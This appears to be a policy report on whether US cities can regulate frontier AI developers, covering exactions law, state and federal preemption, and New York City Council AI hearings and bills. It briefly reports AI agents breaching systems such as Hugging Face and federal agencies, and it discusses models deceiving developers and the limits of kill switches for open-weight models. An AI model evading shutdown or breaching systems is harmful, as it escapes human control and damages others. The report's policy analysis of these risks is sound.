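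In *Dolan v. City of Tigard* (1994), an Oregon city required a store owner to give up land for drainage and a bicycle path before she could enlarge her shop. The demands had some connection to flooding and traffic, but the city had not shown that they were proportionate to the extra flooding and traffic the larger shop would cause.

The two cases created a two-part test. A permit condition must have an "essential nexus", or close connection, to the government's interest in land use, and "rough proportionality" to the project's effects. In *Sheetz v. El Dorado County* (2024), the Court gave the example of a planning commission that refuses a building permit unless the owner hosts its holiday party. The commission would have no legitimate land-use reason for that demand.

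A city cannot avoid the test by asking for money or by refusing the permit. In the US Supreme Court's *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), a Florida landowner had offered to protect almost three-quarters of his property from development. The district rejected his plan when he would not also pay to improve public land elsewhere. The Court ruled 5–4 that the test applied even though the district had taken nothing from him. In *Sheetz*, a dispute over a $23,420 traffic fee, the Court unanimously extended the test to conditions set by legislation. It did not decide how closely a fee for a whole class of properties must match the effects of each property.

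Most of the Minneapolis terms fit the test easily. A noisy cooling system disturbs the neighbors, so a city can require its owner to reduce the noise. The connection is much weaker for a dangerous model, because the risk would not be concentrated near the building. Minneapolis could argue that a catastrophe would also harm its residents, but it would struggle to show how much one building added to a worldwide risk.

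The exactions cases concern demands for property or money. They would apply directly if a city charged a data center $10 million for AI safety research. An audit requirement gives the city neither land nor money, so a court might decide that their test does not apply. The developer could still argue that state zoning law does not authorize the condition, or that a state law on frontier AI preempts it. The law firm Vorys adds that rules are easier to challenge when political pressure explains them better than planning goals do.

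That last argument creates a problem for councils. CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium* describes an exit poll in which voters who thought AI does more harm than good tended to oppose a data center in their community. A council member who openly opposes a project for the same reason may give the developer useful evidence in court.

### What a developer can win

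A developer can ask a court to strike down a condition or a moratorium, and in some cases seek damages. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* describes a company's $100 million lawsuit over a moratorium in Hill County, Texas. The county rescinded the moratorium two weeks after adopting it, and the company dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees. The county's position was unusually weak because Texas counties generally lack the zoning powers that cities have.

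Developers also claim vested rights, which protect an already approved project from later rule changes. In North Carolina, a company is suing to invalidate Chatham County's moratorium. The company says it spent more than $11 million on a planned 750-megawatt data center after the county confirmed that zoning allowed the project.

Arizona landowners have another remedy under Proposition 207, which lets them seek compensation when a local rule reduces the value of their property. TMR Investors sued the town of Marana for $350 million over its data center rules, according to *Marana council delays vote on data center zoning exception*. The town proposed to settle by excusing the company from a rezoning, but the council split 3–3 and postponed its decision. Even if the claim is inflated, a town has to take a demand of that size seriously.

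### State laws that protect computing

Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed in 2025, would make a local condition on AI models even harder to defend. It allows governments to restrict the private ownership or lawful use of computing resources only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The act counts preventing nuisances from a data center's physical infrastructure as such an interest, so a Montana city could defend a noise limit more easily than a rule about which models a company may train. Preventing a catastrophe is surely a compelling interest too, but the city would have to show that its own permit condition was necessary to prevent one.

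A 2025 West Virginia law bars local ordinances that "limit, in any way" the construction or operation of a "high impact data center project". Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* reports that few states have passed laws specifically removing local power over data centers, though New Hampshire was considering a weaker one.

State laws unrelated to AI can also limit what cities require of data centers. Minnesota's building code controls building components and systems, so Minneapolis cannot write its own rules for them even when residents complain about energy, water or noise.

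### Bargaining for safety terms

A city might get further by negotiating. In a community benefit agreement, a developer promises a community money, jobs or other benefits, usually in return for support or approval. The agreement can include terms that a city would struggle to impose. Marana's proposed settlement would have required TMR to pay $4 million for public infrastructure and give 15 acres to a veterans' cemetery, which has little to do with a data center's effects.

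A benefit agreement is legally safest when the developer can refuse it and still get its permit. Michigan legislators have proposed a law that would bar local governments from approving a data center until its operator signs such an agreement. Under that law, demanding terms unrelated to the data center's effects could again conflict with *Koontz*.

The agreements and proposals so far concern ordinary local benefits. Michigan's bill covers subjects including local hiring, water use and the cost of infrastructure. New York's planned framework for local negotiations adds childcare, wages and apprenticeships. Under a proposed agreement in Wilmington, Ohio, Amazon would pay up to $39.5 million for roads, water and sewers, and the city would reserve 613,500 gallons of water a day for the company, according to WCPO's *Wilmington weighs 20-year water and sewer deal for Amazon data center*. None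 of these includes a term on AI safety, and no agreement with an American city appears to.

One reason is that the company negotiating with the city may not develop AI. TMR owns land, and Marana's draft refers to whatever developer might build there later. Even a landlord that can promise to keep its generators quiet cannot promise that a future tenant will test its models. A city could reasonably ask the operator to name its main tenants and say whether any of them trains frontier models there. The answer would be useful even if the city had no power to act on it.

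### Would a refused project move?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many refused data centers are built elsewhere. CBS News reported that the developer of a project in Prosper, Texas, withdrew it hours before the town council was due to discuss it. Another developer dropped a plan to buy a former newspaper printing plant in Minneapolis after residents objected. These cases show that opposition can end a proposal, but they are little evidence of how much computing capacity the industry loses.

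Tucson's experience shows the limits of refusing a data center. In August 2025 the city council voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a large data center that would have used city water. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, kept the site, which was outside the city limits, and switched to a cooling system that needed far less water. The city protected its water but gave up most of its say over the project.

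Moving to a new site can be expensive, because a developer may wait years for a utility to supply enough power. Some arithmetic gives an idea of what a delay is worth. Suppose the owner of a 750-megawatt data center like the one planned in Chatham County could charge $150 a month for each kilowatt, an assumed figure:

750,000 kilowatts × $150 = $112.5 million a month.

A six-month delay would then postpone $675 million in rent, about 60 times what the Chatham County developer says it had already spent. That figure overstates the loss, since a large site opens in stages and the owner can collect the rent later. But it explains why a developer might agree to spend tens of millions of dollars on pipes and roads to start sooner.

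An AI company would probably be much less willing to give up control over its models than to make other concessions. If one city insisted on approving its training runs, the company could look for space elsewhere, and the landlord could look for another tenant. The city has the most leverage when a site has electricity that the developer cannot find anywhere else, but even then it would probably get more money or quieter machines rather than a say in training.

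### Slower construction, with no say over training

A permit covers a building, which may have many tenants. Minneapolis has eight downtown data centers that serve technology companies, according to FOX 9's *Minneapolis Downtown Council CEO calls for veto of data center ordinance*. Some computers in such a building might train a model while others run finished models for customers or store a hospital's records. A company can also move chips from one task to another without altering the building.

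Limits on data-center size affect training somewhat more directly, because the largest training runs need huge numbers of chips that can communicate quickly. In New Orleans, *Preliminary Staff Report* (Bryan, Lebailleux and colleagues, 2026) recommended approving a proposal to prohibit large and hyperscale data centers. The ban would make it difficult to train a frontier model at a single site in the city. It would also exclude equally large centers that only run finished models, and developers could still train elsewhere.

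Many local restrictions together could slow construction. Columbia Law School cites a tracker that counted at least 100 moratoria. In April, *Moratorium Nation* (Bommarito, 2026) described new, extended or replacement moratoria appearing almost weekly. States can act on a larger scale. In July, New York's governor imposed a one-year pause on discretionary environmental permits for data centers expected to draw more than 50 megawatts.

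If these measures left developers short of computing power, some training runs would probably start later or be smaller. But each developer would decide what to cut, and could delay its next model, limit customers' use of the current one, or use less computing power for safety tests. Permits can therefore slow the overall growth of AI, but they do not control what developers train or how carefully they train it.

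Senator Bernie Sanders's March 2026 bill would use construction as leverage at the national level by stopping new data centers until legislation protects the public from the dangers of AI. Unlike a city, Congress would not have to justify the pause by its effect on a particular neighborhood. But developers could still train models in the data centers they already have.

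## State and federal claims to regulate frontier developers

Congress has not yet passed a law specifically for frontier developers, but California, New York and Illinois have. Their laws require these companies to explain how they manage catastrophic risk, the subject a worried city council would most want to regulate. State and federal governments can also bar cities from regulating it. The table shows how far each measure restricted cities at the start of December 2026.

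| Measure | Effect on city rules for frontier developers | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Bars local rules on catastrophic risk adopted since 1 January 2025 | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | No express bar confirmed | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Ten-year federal moratorium | Would have stopped cities from enforcing laws that regulate AI | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 |
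| Executive Order 14365 | No direct effect, but it created a team to sue over state AI laws | In force |
| FTC policy statement | No direct effect, but it offers courts a theory of preemption | Proposed |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | Would bar new duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act, November 2026 plan | Would spare stronger state laws; unclear for cities | Outline only |

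### California's Senate Bill 53

California is home to most of the world's leading AI companies, as Lawfare points out, so its law matters well beyond the state. According to the text in AGORA, any frontier developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report on its intended uses and restrictions. A large frontier developer must also:

- publish a framework describing how it tests for dangerous abilities, protects unreleased models from theft, and manages the risks of using models internally;
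- follow that framework, and explain any material change to it within 30 days;
- summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk for each new model, and state how far outside evaluators took part;
- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to report a danger inside the company.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They may not retaliate against safety staff who take serious concerns to the attorney general or a federal authority.

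SB 53 has each developer write its own safety framework and lets the state penalize developers that break theirs, but the law sets no safety standard itself. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold. The law also defines incidents narrowly, so that losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A similar breach that injured nobody would have to qualify on other grounds, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that showed a much greater catastrophic risk.

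A clause near the end of the act overrides any local rule specifically about "the regulation of frontier developers with respect to their management of catastrophic risk". It applies to cities, counties, local agencies and any "city and county", which is San Francisco's legal form. It covers rules adopted since 1 January 2025, six days before the bill was introduced, so no city could have avoided it by passing an ordinance while the legislature was debating.

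The law firm O'Melveny reads the clause as preempting any local regulation of how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco therefore can't require OpenAI to hire an outside auditor before a dangerous training run, even though the company is based there. A general fire code still applies to OpenAI's offices because it isn't specifically about frontier developers. The city can also regulate a landlord or hospital that uses a model, unless another state or federal law prevents it.

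Rules about smaller harms are a harder case. San Francisco could try to make developers report any AI agent that breaks into a local company's computers and causes $10 million in damage, far below the $1 billion in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. Read literally, the clause doesn't cover that rule. A developer would reply that the same safeguards prevent small and large losses of control, so the city is in effect regulating how it manages catastrophic risk. A court could reasonably accept either argument.

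The act gives cities very little in return. Only the attorney general can seek its penalties. State officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but the act doesn't list cities as recipients. The one exception is that a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which can be a local police or public safety agency. San Francisco's police might therefore hear of such a risk, but its Board of Supervisors would have no right to earlier reports that might have helped prevent it.

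### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law, SB 53, more closely. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours, much faster than California requires. New York also requires a disclosure statement, which has no equivalent in SB 53. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers. Neither New York nor California requires outside audits, but Illinois does, according to DLA Piper.

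It is unclear whether the RAISE Act bars city law. No clause like California's has been found, but that is weak evidence that none exists, because summaries can easily omit a short clause among a bill's closing provisions. If the act contains one, New York City may have as little room to regulate frontier developers as San Francisco.

If state law doesn't expressly preempt city rules, a developer could still argue that the legislature meant to occupy the field or that a city rule conflicts with the state's. A city requirement for one more report would be fairly easy to defend, since a company could comply with both laws. A city ban on training a model would be harder to defend if the developer had met all the state's conditions for training it. Preemption matters a great deal for the bills before the City Council.

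### From a moratorium to an executive order

The broadest federal attempt to stop local AI laws was a ten-year moratorium in a 2025 tax and spending bill. Under it, "no state or political subdivision" could enforce laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems (quoted in Hung 2026). A company might have used it to challenge a city's limit on chatbots or its ban on facial recognition. Hung objects that the moratorium would have blocked even state laws that served federal aims, without putting any federal oversight in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

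President Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to fight state AI laws in court. It also denied states with "onerous" AI laws part of the money from a federal broadband program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

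An executive order can't repeal a state law or a city ordinance, so the task force has to persuade a court that the Constitution or a federal statute already overrides it. The order is aimed at states, but the same legal arguments would work against a city, because federal law overrides local rules as well as state ones.

A lawsuit can affect a law before a judge rules. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged Colorado's AI Act in court. In May 2026, before any ruling, the state replaced the act with a weaker law that mainly requires notice. It isn't clear how much the lawsuits contributed to that decision, but a small city with few lawyers would have even more reason to settle.

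The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, voted 2–0 on 1 July 2026 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. The proposal treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted" to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC, a privacy group that has opposed each of these federal moves, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

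EPIC has the better argument about the statement itself. A federal agency can sometimes override state law with a binding regulation that Congress has authorized, but a policy statement only announces how the agency interprets existing law. A judge could still find that interpretation persuasive, though it would probably be harder to apply to SB 53 than to Colorado's original act, because SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and follow their own safety plans.

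### What the FRONTIER Act would take from cities

The FRONTIER Act began as a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it with four colleagues in June 2026 (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). For three years, it would have preempted state laws that specifically regulate AI development. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but concluded that its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall.

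Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the draft and introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. It would impose tougher duties than SB 53. Large developers would need an independent audit every year, and the largest would also have to give a federally licensed verifier continuing access to their records. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53 gives no California official a comparable power.

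In exchange, section 9(b) would stop any "State or political subdivision of a State" from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas:

- **Risk transparency:** telling the public or a government how they manage catastrophic risk, or how a model performed in tests for it.
- **Outside review:** audits and certification related to catastrophic risk, including any approval required before a developer may train or release a model.
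- **Incident reporting:** reports of events such as stolen model parameters, loss of control over a deployed model, or a failed safety measure.

Cities are therefore covered, so a council couldn't require a developer to publish its test results, hire an auditor, or report an escaped agent to city hall. The bill lets state attorneys general who opt in receive federal reports and enforce penalties, but the sponsors' summary mentions no such role for cities.

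Some of the bill's wording could be disputed in court. Its main duties apply to companies that meet its computing and spending thresholds, but under section 9 almost anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model is a developer. A state or city might therefore be unable to require safety disclosures from a small laboratory that doesn't have to make any to the federal government.

The word "new" is also ambiguous. It could mean duties created after the bill becomes law, which would spare SB 53, or duties beyond those in the federal law. The Office of Rep. Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the clause's targets, which supports the second reading, but judges start with the statute's text.

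A complete ban on developing a certain kind of model doesn't clearly fall within any of the three areas. It requires no disclosure, audit or incident report. The clause on outside review covers rules that make training conditional on approval, so a city might have a better case for a complete ban than for a licensing system. A developer could still argue that the ban obstructs a federal plan for managing the same risks. It would be strange for Congress to stop a city from asking for a safety report but let it ban the research completely.

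Section 9 would also explicitly allow states and cities to keep enforcing generally applicable laws, protecting minors from AI, and regulating companies and people who use AI systems. But rules for users could not impose duties on developers about how they build, test or release models. A city could probably forbid landlords to screen tenants with a chatbot, but a rule allowing only chatbots whose developers had submitted to a city audit would be easier to challenge in court.

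The exception for government purchasing is poorly drafted. Its opening words protect the authority of a state "or political subdivision", but the purchasing clause covers only procurement and use of AI "by State governments". Taken literally, the exception would protect a city's power to write rules for the state's purchases but not for the city's own. Congress could fix this by adding local governments to the clause. Until it does, contract terms would be safer for a city than an ordinance, as they are in Texas.

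The preemption in H.R. 9925, the July text, has no expiration date, unlike that in the June draft. At a panel on 1 December, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected to the June draft's three-year limit on state action, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His objection would be stronger against H.R. 9925, which covers fewer subjects but would last until Congress changed it.

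### The November plan and the midterm elections

The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing AI systems after the Hugging Face breach (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan's outline of 19 November would replace section 9's general bar with floor preemption, which would spare stronger state laws.

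*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a Politico report that Trahan may advance this version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. This version would also expand incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement. Those additions would cover internal development, the stage cities find hardest to observe.

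The midterm elections helped the proposal to make federal standards a floor. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and a 56–44 majority in the Senate. Representative Ted Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as their caucus chair, has said he would reject a bill that makes federal standards a ceiling, and he is drafting his own bill that makes them a floor (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)).

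These majorities don't guarantee a law. H.R. 9925 expires with the current Congress in early January, so Trahan would have to introduce a new bill. Trump, whose White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", could veto a bill that left stronger state rules in place. If every member voted, Democrats would need as many as 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate to override a veto. None of the three speakers on the 1 December panel, who included a tech industry lobbyist and EPIC's director, predicted that a comprehensive federal AI law would pass within a year.

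A federal floor would also need a way to compare laws. Two audits a year are clearly stricter than one, but it is much harder to say whether a city's public hearing protects people better than a confidential review by a federally licensed expert. The reported outline refers to stronger state laws, and without the bill's text nobody can tell whether stronger city laws would also stay in force. Even if they did, San Francisco would not benefit, because the floor would leave California's ban on local rules in place.

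### One national standard or many experiments

Obernolte wants a uniform standard to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, gives an example from online safety. Some laws require a service to verify users' ages, while others limit how far it can collect or keep the information needed to do so. He also warns that varying definitions of AI products and inconsistent duties could drive small businesses out of some states.

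This is a serious problem for consumer products, but frontier laws are a weak example of it because only three states have them, their thresholds are nearly the same, and the heaviest duties fall on companies that can afford compliance staff. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast, but most of them must deal with something other than catastrophic risk. CCIA also claims that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

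A better argument for national rules is that a catastrophe wouldn't stop at a state line. If a model helped someone make a biological weapon in Nevada, California's residents would be in danger however carefully their state had regulated. Fiefia, who opposes broad preemption, agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he would leave children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states. Unlike a city, a national regulator could also stop a dangerous training run wherever it took place.

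But a national standard protects people only if Congress enacts one. Since the moratorium failed, the federal government has tried to override state AI laws mainly through executive action, and the first frontier safety rules came from the states. In June 2026, 203 legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. They warned that technology companies would use the freeze to challenge other state laws in court, according to Broadband Breakfast.

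The FRONTIER Act is good evidence that state experiments help. Its definition of catastrophic risk is almost the same as SB 53's, and it uses the same computing threshold. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the June draft incorporated many provisions from state frontier laws. DLA Piper considers Illinois's audit requirement the closest parallel to the federal draft's system of outside verifiers. Congress would have had much less state law to draw on if the moratorium had passed.

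So far, however, the states have supplied legal wording but few results. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, and California's first public summary of incidents isn't due until January 2027. New York's law hasn't taken effect. The three laws are also so similar that they test only a few ideas. A federal law that permanently replaced them now would end the experiment before anyone knew whether publishing safety frameworks makes developers more careful.

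Governments can reduce duplication without banning state rules. SB 53 lets California's emergency office accept federal incident reporting in place of its own if the federal standard is at least as strict. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. A developer could then meet one demanding standard in most places, while a state that discovered a new danger could still act on it. The same arrangement could give cities a role, but only in states that hadn't already barred them from regulating the subject.

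## The New York City Council's frontier AI bills of 2026

New York City may still be able to regulate frontier developers, because nobody has confirmed that the RAISE Act forbids local rules for them. On 25 September 2026 City Council Speaker Julie Menin announced ten AI bills. The most ambitious would stop companies from selling an AI system in the city until an outside expert had checked it. No other city had tried to regulate frontier developers directly and so fully.

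Menin once ran the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, and she approaches AI much as a consumer regulator would. She complained that the city regulates barber shops and nail salons while AI has very little regulation, Gioino (2026) reported in *New York City writes bill to rein in AI*. She hopes the bills will "spur action by the federal government and other jurisdictions", according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. The antismoking study offers some support for that hope, since it found that city laws made state laws more likely where legislatures were full-time, as New York's is.

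### What the bills would require

The table combines accounts from Chen (2026), *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, and Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat*. The first two proposals are both in the lead bill.

| Proposal | Who is bound | What triggers it | Who would check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third-party validation | Businesses that market, sell or deploy an AI system in the city | Marketing, sale or deployment there | An outside validator, then the city |
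| Human-operated shutdown, or "kill switch" | The same businesses | The same events | The city, with penalties of up to $25,000 per instance for breaking either rule |
| Right to sue | Companies without reasonable safeguards against foreseeable misuse | Harm to a person | A court |
| Incident reports within 24 hours | City contractors | An AI safety incident | Probably the agency that holds the contract |
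| Share of fines | No one new; the city pays people who report violations | A complaint that leads the city to recover money | The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection |
| Whistleblower protection | Employers of the workers it protects | A report of a substantial and specific threat to public health or safety | The city, which would report on complaints to the mayor and council |

Another bill would require agencies to report how AI affects their workforce. CBS News' *Elon Musk's SpaceX to testify at NYC Council meeting on AI safety* also reports bills on chatbot data privacy and unauthorized AI depictions of public officials, and KSAT mentions one that would require companies to disclose information about AI tools. These bring the total to nine, though some may overlap. The subject of the tenth is unclear from news coverage.

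The reports also disagree about which systems the lead bill covers. Chen says it covers any AI system, while Shore News Network says it covers only certain models. A broad version could cover a Brooklyn shop that puts a chatbot on its website as well as the company that trained the model. The council claims authority over businesses that have a presence in the city and serve its residents, according to World Journal's *紐約市議會推AI監管 擬設「緊急終止開關」、獎勵吹哨者*. A foreign developer with New York customers but no office there might therefore escape the rules.

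It is also unclear what a validator would have to establish. World Journal reports that outside experts would verify a company's own safety claims, in which case a company could make verification easy by claiming very little. Shore News Network describes a broader review of performance, privacy, disparate impact and safety. Even under the broader review, the council would need to decide what counts as passing, and it has no equivalent of the NIH guidelines to borrow from.

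### The hearing of 5 October

All 51 council members sat as a Committee of the Whole for the first time since 2022. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, a public archive, lists 106 speakers over ten hours and eight minutes, an average of less than six minutes each, including the council members' own questions. By comparison, the Cambridge board spent 75 hours hearing testimony about a single laboratory technique.

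Former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described a reckless culture at the companies. Jacob Coxon blamed a "startup mindset" of moving fast and fixing things later. He told the council that nobody yet knows how to control any AI system, and he doubted that the lead bill would be enough. He said kill switches "may be helpful in the short term" but called for some kind of slowdown in the development of frontier models, which none of the council's reported bills would provide.

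Menin had invited the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to testify, but the companies sent other representatives, who appeared by video. These witnesses were open to some of the council's suggestions. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, welcomed "smart regulation" and a role for state and local governments.

Menin asked each company to quantify the risk in the worst catastrophic scenario. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know and didn't think it mattered whether the chance was 1, 10 or 20 percent, because none of those levels was remotely acceptable. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". That was a little unfair, because Dwyer had admitted uncertainty and given a demanding condition for training a model. It would have been more useful to ask how OpenAI decides whether a model meets that condition and who inside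 the company can say no.

Menin also asked the four companies to promise under oath not to release a model that failed an internal test or an outside evaluation, according to EFE's *SpaceX testifica ante el Concejo Municipal de Nueva York*, which does not report their answers. Such a promise would be useful, although a company that designs its own tests also decides what counts as failure. Jumaane Williams, the city's elected public advocate, asked which guardrail the companies would resist most, according to a press release by the NYC Public Advocate (2026), which also omits their replies. OpenAI's Sam Altman had already objected to one possible guardrail in 2025, when he told senators that requiring government approval to release AI would be a disaster.

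Mayor Zohran Mamdani's administration was due to send four officials, from the consumer department, the Office of Technology and Innovation, its cyber command and the emergency management office. These agencies would have to carry out much of the package, so their views are important. But news coverage focused on the companies and the former employees, and the administration's position on the bills remains unclear. EPIC (2026) also sent a lawyer, whose testimony it summarized as a call to address the AI harms already affecting New Yorkers.

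### The subpoena to SpaceX

Elon Musk merged xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. SpaceX was the only one of the five companies that would not agree to appear. On 28 September, Menin and the council's general counsel issued a subpoena ordering Musk or another representative to testify, according to Bot Mutiny's *SpaceX Agrees to Testify to NYC Council on AI Safety After Subpoena* (2026). It was Menin's first subpoena as speaker, according to *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk's SpaceXAI* (Tissera, 2026).

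SpaceX responded to the subpoena but sent nobody on 5 October. Menin said the council would go to court, and the council formally notified the company that it would petition the State Supreme Court, a trial court. SpaceX then asked for a meeting and agreed to testify. TVN24's *Wezwali firmę Muska. SpaceX będzie tłumaczyć się z AI* reported that, by Menin's account, the company gave in two days after the council announced that it would seek enforcement.

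Gabriela Castillo Madrid, a senior director of government affairs at SpaceX, appeared by video before the council's technology committee on 16 October. EFE's *Nueva York considera «inaceptables» las explicaciones de SpaceX* described a session that went badly for the company. Devin Kim, an early employee of the AI unit whom the company had dismissed, testified that SpaceX considered "tasteful nudes" acceptable. Castillo Madrid avoided commenting on his dismissal. Menin said Grok had taken seconds to make sexualized images using her face and had offered options to make them more explicit.

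Carmen De La Rosa, who chairs the committee, complained that the company was "unable to produce answers to basic questions", according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026). Menin called the company's testimony "simply unacceptable" in a statement published in BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*.

### What the power to investigate is worth

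The city charter lets council committees investigate matters within the council's jurisdiction, take testimony under oath and demand documents. This power is unusually quick to use because the council does not have to pass a rule first. It also applies to companies that sell nothing to the city and need no city permit.

The subpoena power succeeded in getting companies to attend. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. The fifth company held out for about two weeks, then gave way without a judge's ruling. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) reports that all four companies at the first hearing had agreed to speak under oath. Doing so exposes them to a legal risk for false statements that they may not face when they publish a blog post.

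The council was much more successful at getting companies to attend than at getting information from them. Companies can choose whom they send, and a government affairs director may not know how engineers test a model. The most specific allegation about SpaceX came from Kim, the former employee, and concerned sexual images, not loss of control. None of the news reports describes a company disclosing a new test result or a previously unknown safety incident to the council.

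The council could probably learn more by demanding documents than by questioning witnesses, because documents written before a dispute are harder to tailor to a hearing. It could ask for the test reports on one named model, the list of people who approved its release, and a record of every incident since a certain date. Companies would object that these documents contain trade secrets, and the council would need someone who could understand them.

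A court fight would also have carried risks for the council. New York subpoenas ordinarily don't reach people outside the state, so Musk himself would have been harder to compel than a company with operations in New York. A company could also have argued that the council had no right to investigate training runs it had no power to regulate. The council had prepared for that argument by writing to SpaceX that it wanted to find out whether AI's risks "warrant immediate legislative action to protect New Yorkers". SpaceX agreed to testify, so no judge had to decide whether that purpose was good enough.

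### Could a developer withdraw from the city?

A company could comply with the lead bill by keeping a model out of New York City. Google kept its Bard chatbot out of a bigger market, the European Union, for several months in 2023 while regulators there asked about privacy. A developer could release a model everywhere else, leave New Yorkers with the previous version, and see whether their complaints changed the council's position.

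A chatbot company would find it harder to withdraw from New York than Uber did from Austin. Uber knows where each ride begins, but a chatbot company usually has to guess a user's location from an internet address. It would also have to decide how to treat a commuter from New Jersey, or a bank with its headquarters in Manhattan and its computers in Virginia. Losing the city's banks, law firms and media companies would cost it far more than losing the city's individual subscribers. Those business customers would press the company and the city to settle, as riders did in the disputes over Uber.

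The size of the penalty depends on what the bill means by an "instance". At Anthropic's reported rate of $47 billion a year, the company takes in about $1,500 a second, so a single penalty of $25,000 would equal about 17 seconds of revenue. If each of 100,000 customers in the city counted as a separate instance, the maximum would be

100,000 × $25,000 = $2.5 billion.

A developer could ignore the smaller penalty but not the larger one. The council should clarify the vague word before it votes, because a court may hesitate to choose the reading that makes the penalty 100,000 times larger.

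Even after a full withdrawal, the company could keep training the model and using it internally, including at an office in Manhattan, as long as internal use didn't count as deployment. Chen reported that the hearing followed a string of incidents in which AI agents broke into computer systems, including those of federal agencies. If an unreleased model did the same during a test, its developer might not yet have marketed, sold or deployed anything in New York, in which case the lead bill would not apply.

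### Shutting down a model that someone else runs

A developer that runs a model in its own data centers can build a kill switch fairly easily. It can cancel customers' access, stop the programs that produce answers, and, as a last resort, turn off the machines. Most services can already do this. It is harder to decide when to shut a model down and how to protect customers that depend on it, such as hospitals. The reported requirement covers the technical ability to shut a model down. News accounts mention neither a duty to do so in an emergency nor a city official who could order it.

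Requiring that a human operator be able to stop a model makes much less sense when the model is open-weight. Suppose a Manhattan bank downloads one and runs it on its own computers. The bank's engineers can stop that copy, but the developer can't. If the law treats the bank as the human operator, almost any open-weight model passes, because anyone running a program can turn off the computer. If the law requires the developer to be able to stop every copy, no ordinary open-weight model passes. A developer could build in a remote switch, but a user with the full parameters and the software could remove it.

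A thief or a malicious user would also ignore the rule. The council could reasonably require each business that deploys an open-weight model to control its own copy. That requirement would help with malfunctions, but it would not affect copies outside the city, and it probably shouldn't be called a defense against losing control of the model.

### Who would judge a validation report?

The consumer department is the most likely enforcer because the complaints bill would send reports of violations there. Its staff can check whether a company has a validation report. Judging whether the tests in that report could detect a dangerous ability takes technical expertise, which the department may struggle to hire because companies pay technical staff far more than a city agency can.

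The department has enforced a related law since July 2023. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year and publish the results. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), students checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers had wide discretion to decide that it didn't cover their tools. A similar gap in the validation bill would be more serious, since the city might never see the models that most needed checking.

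The Office of Algorithmic Accountability's job is to oversee city agencies' tools, as the New York City Council (2025) explained when it passed the law, so the office is less suited to the work than it sounds. Its small planned staff would struggle to do even that job. De La Rosa has called for progress on oversight by the office as part of the council's next steps.

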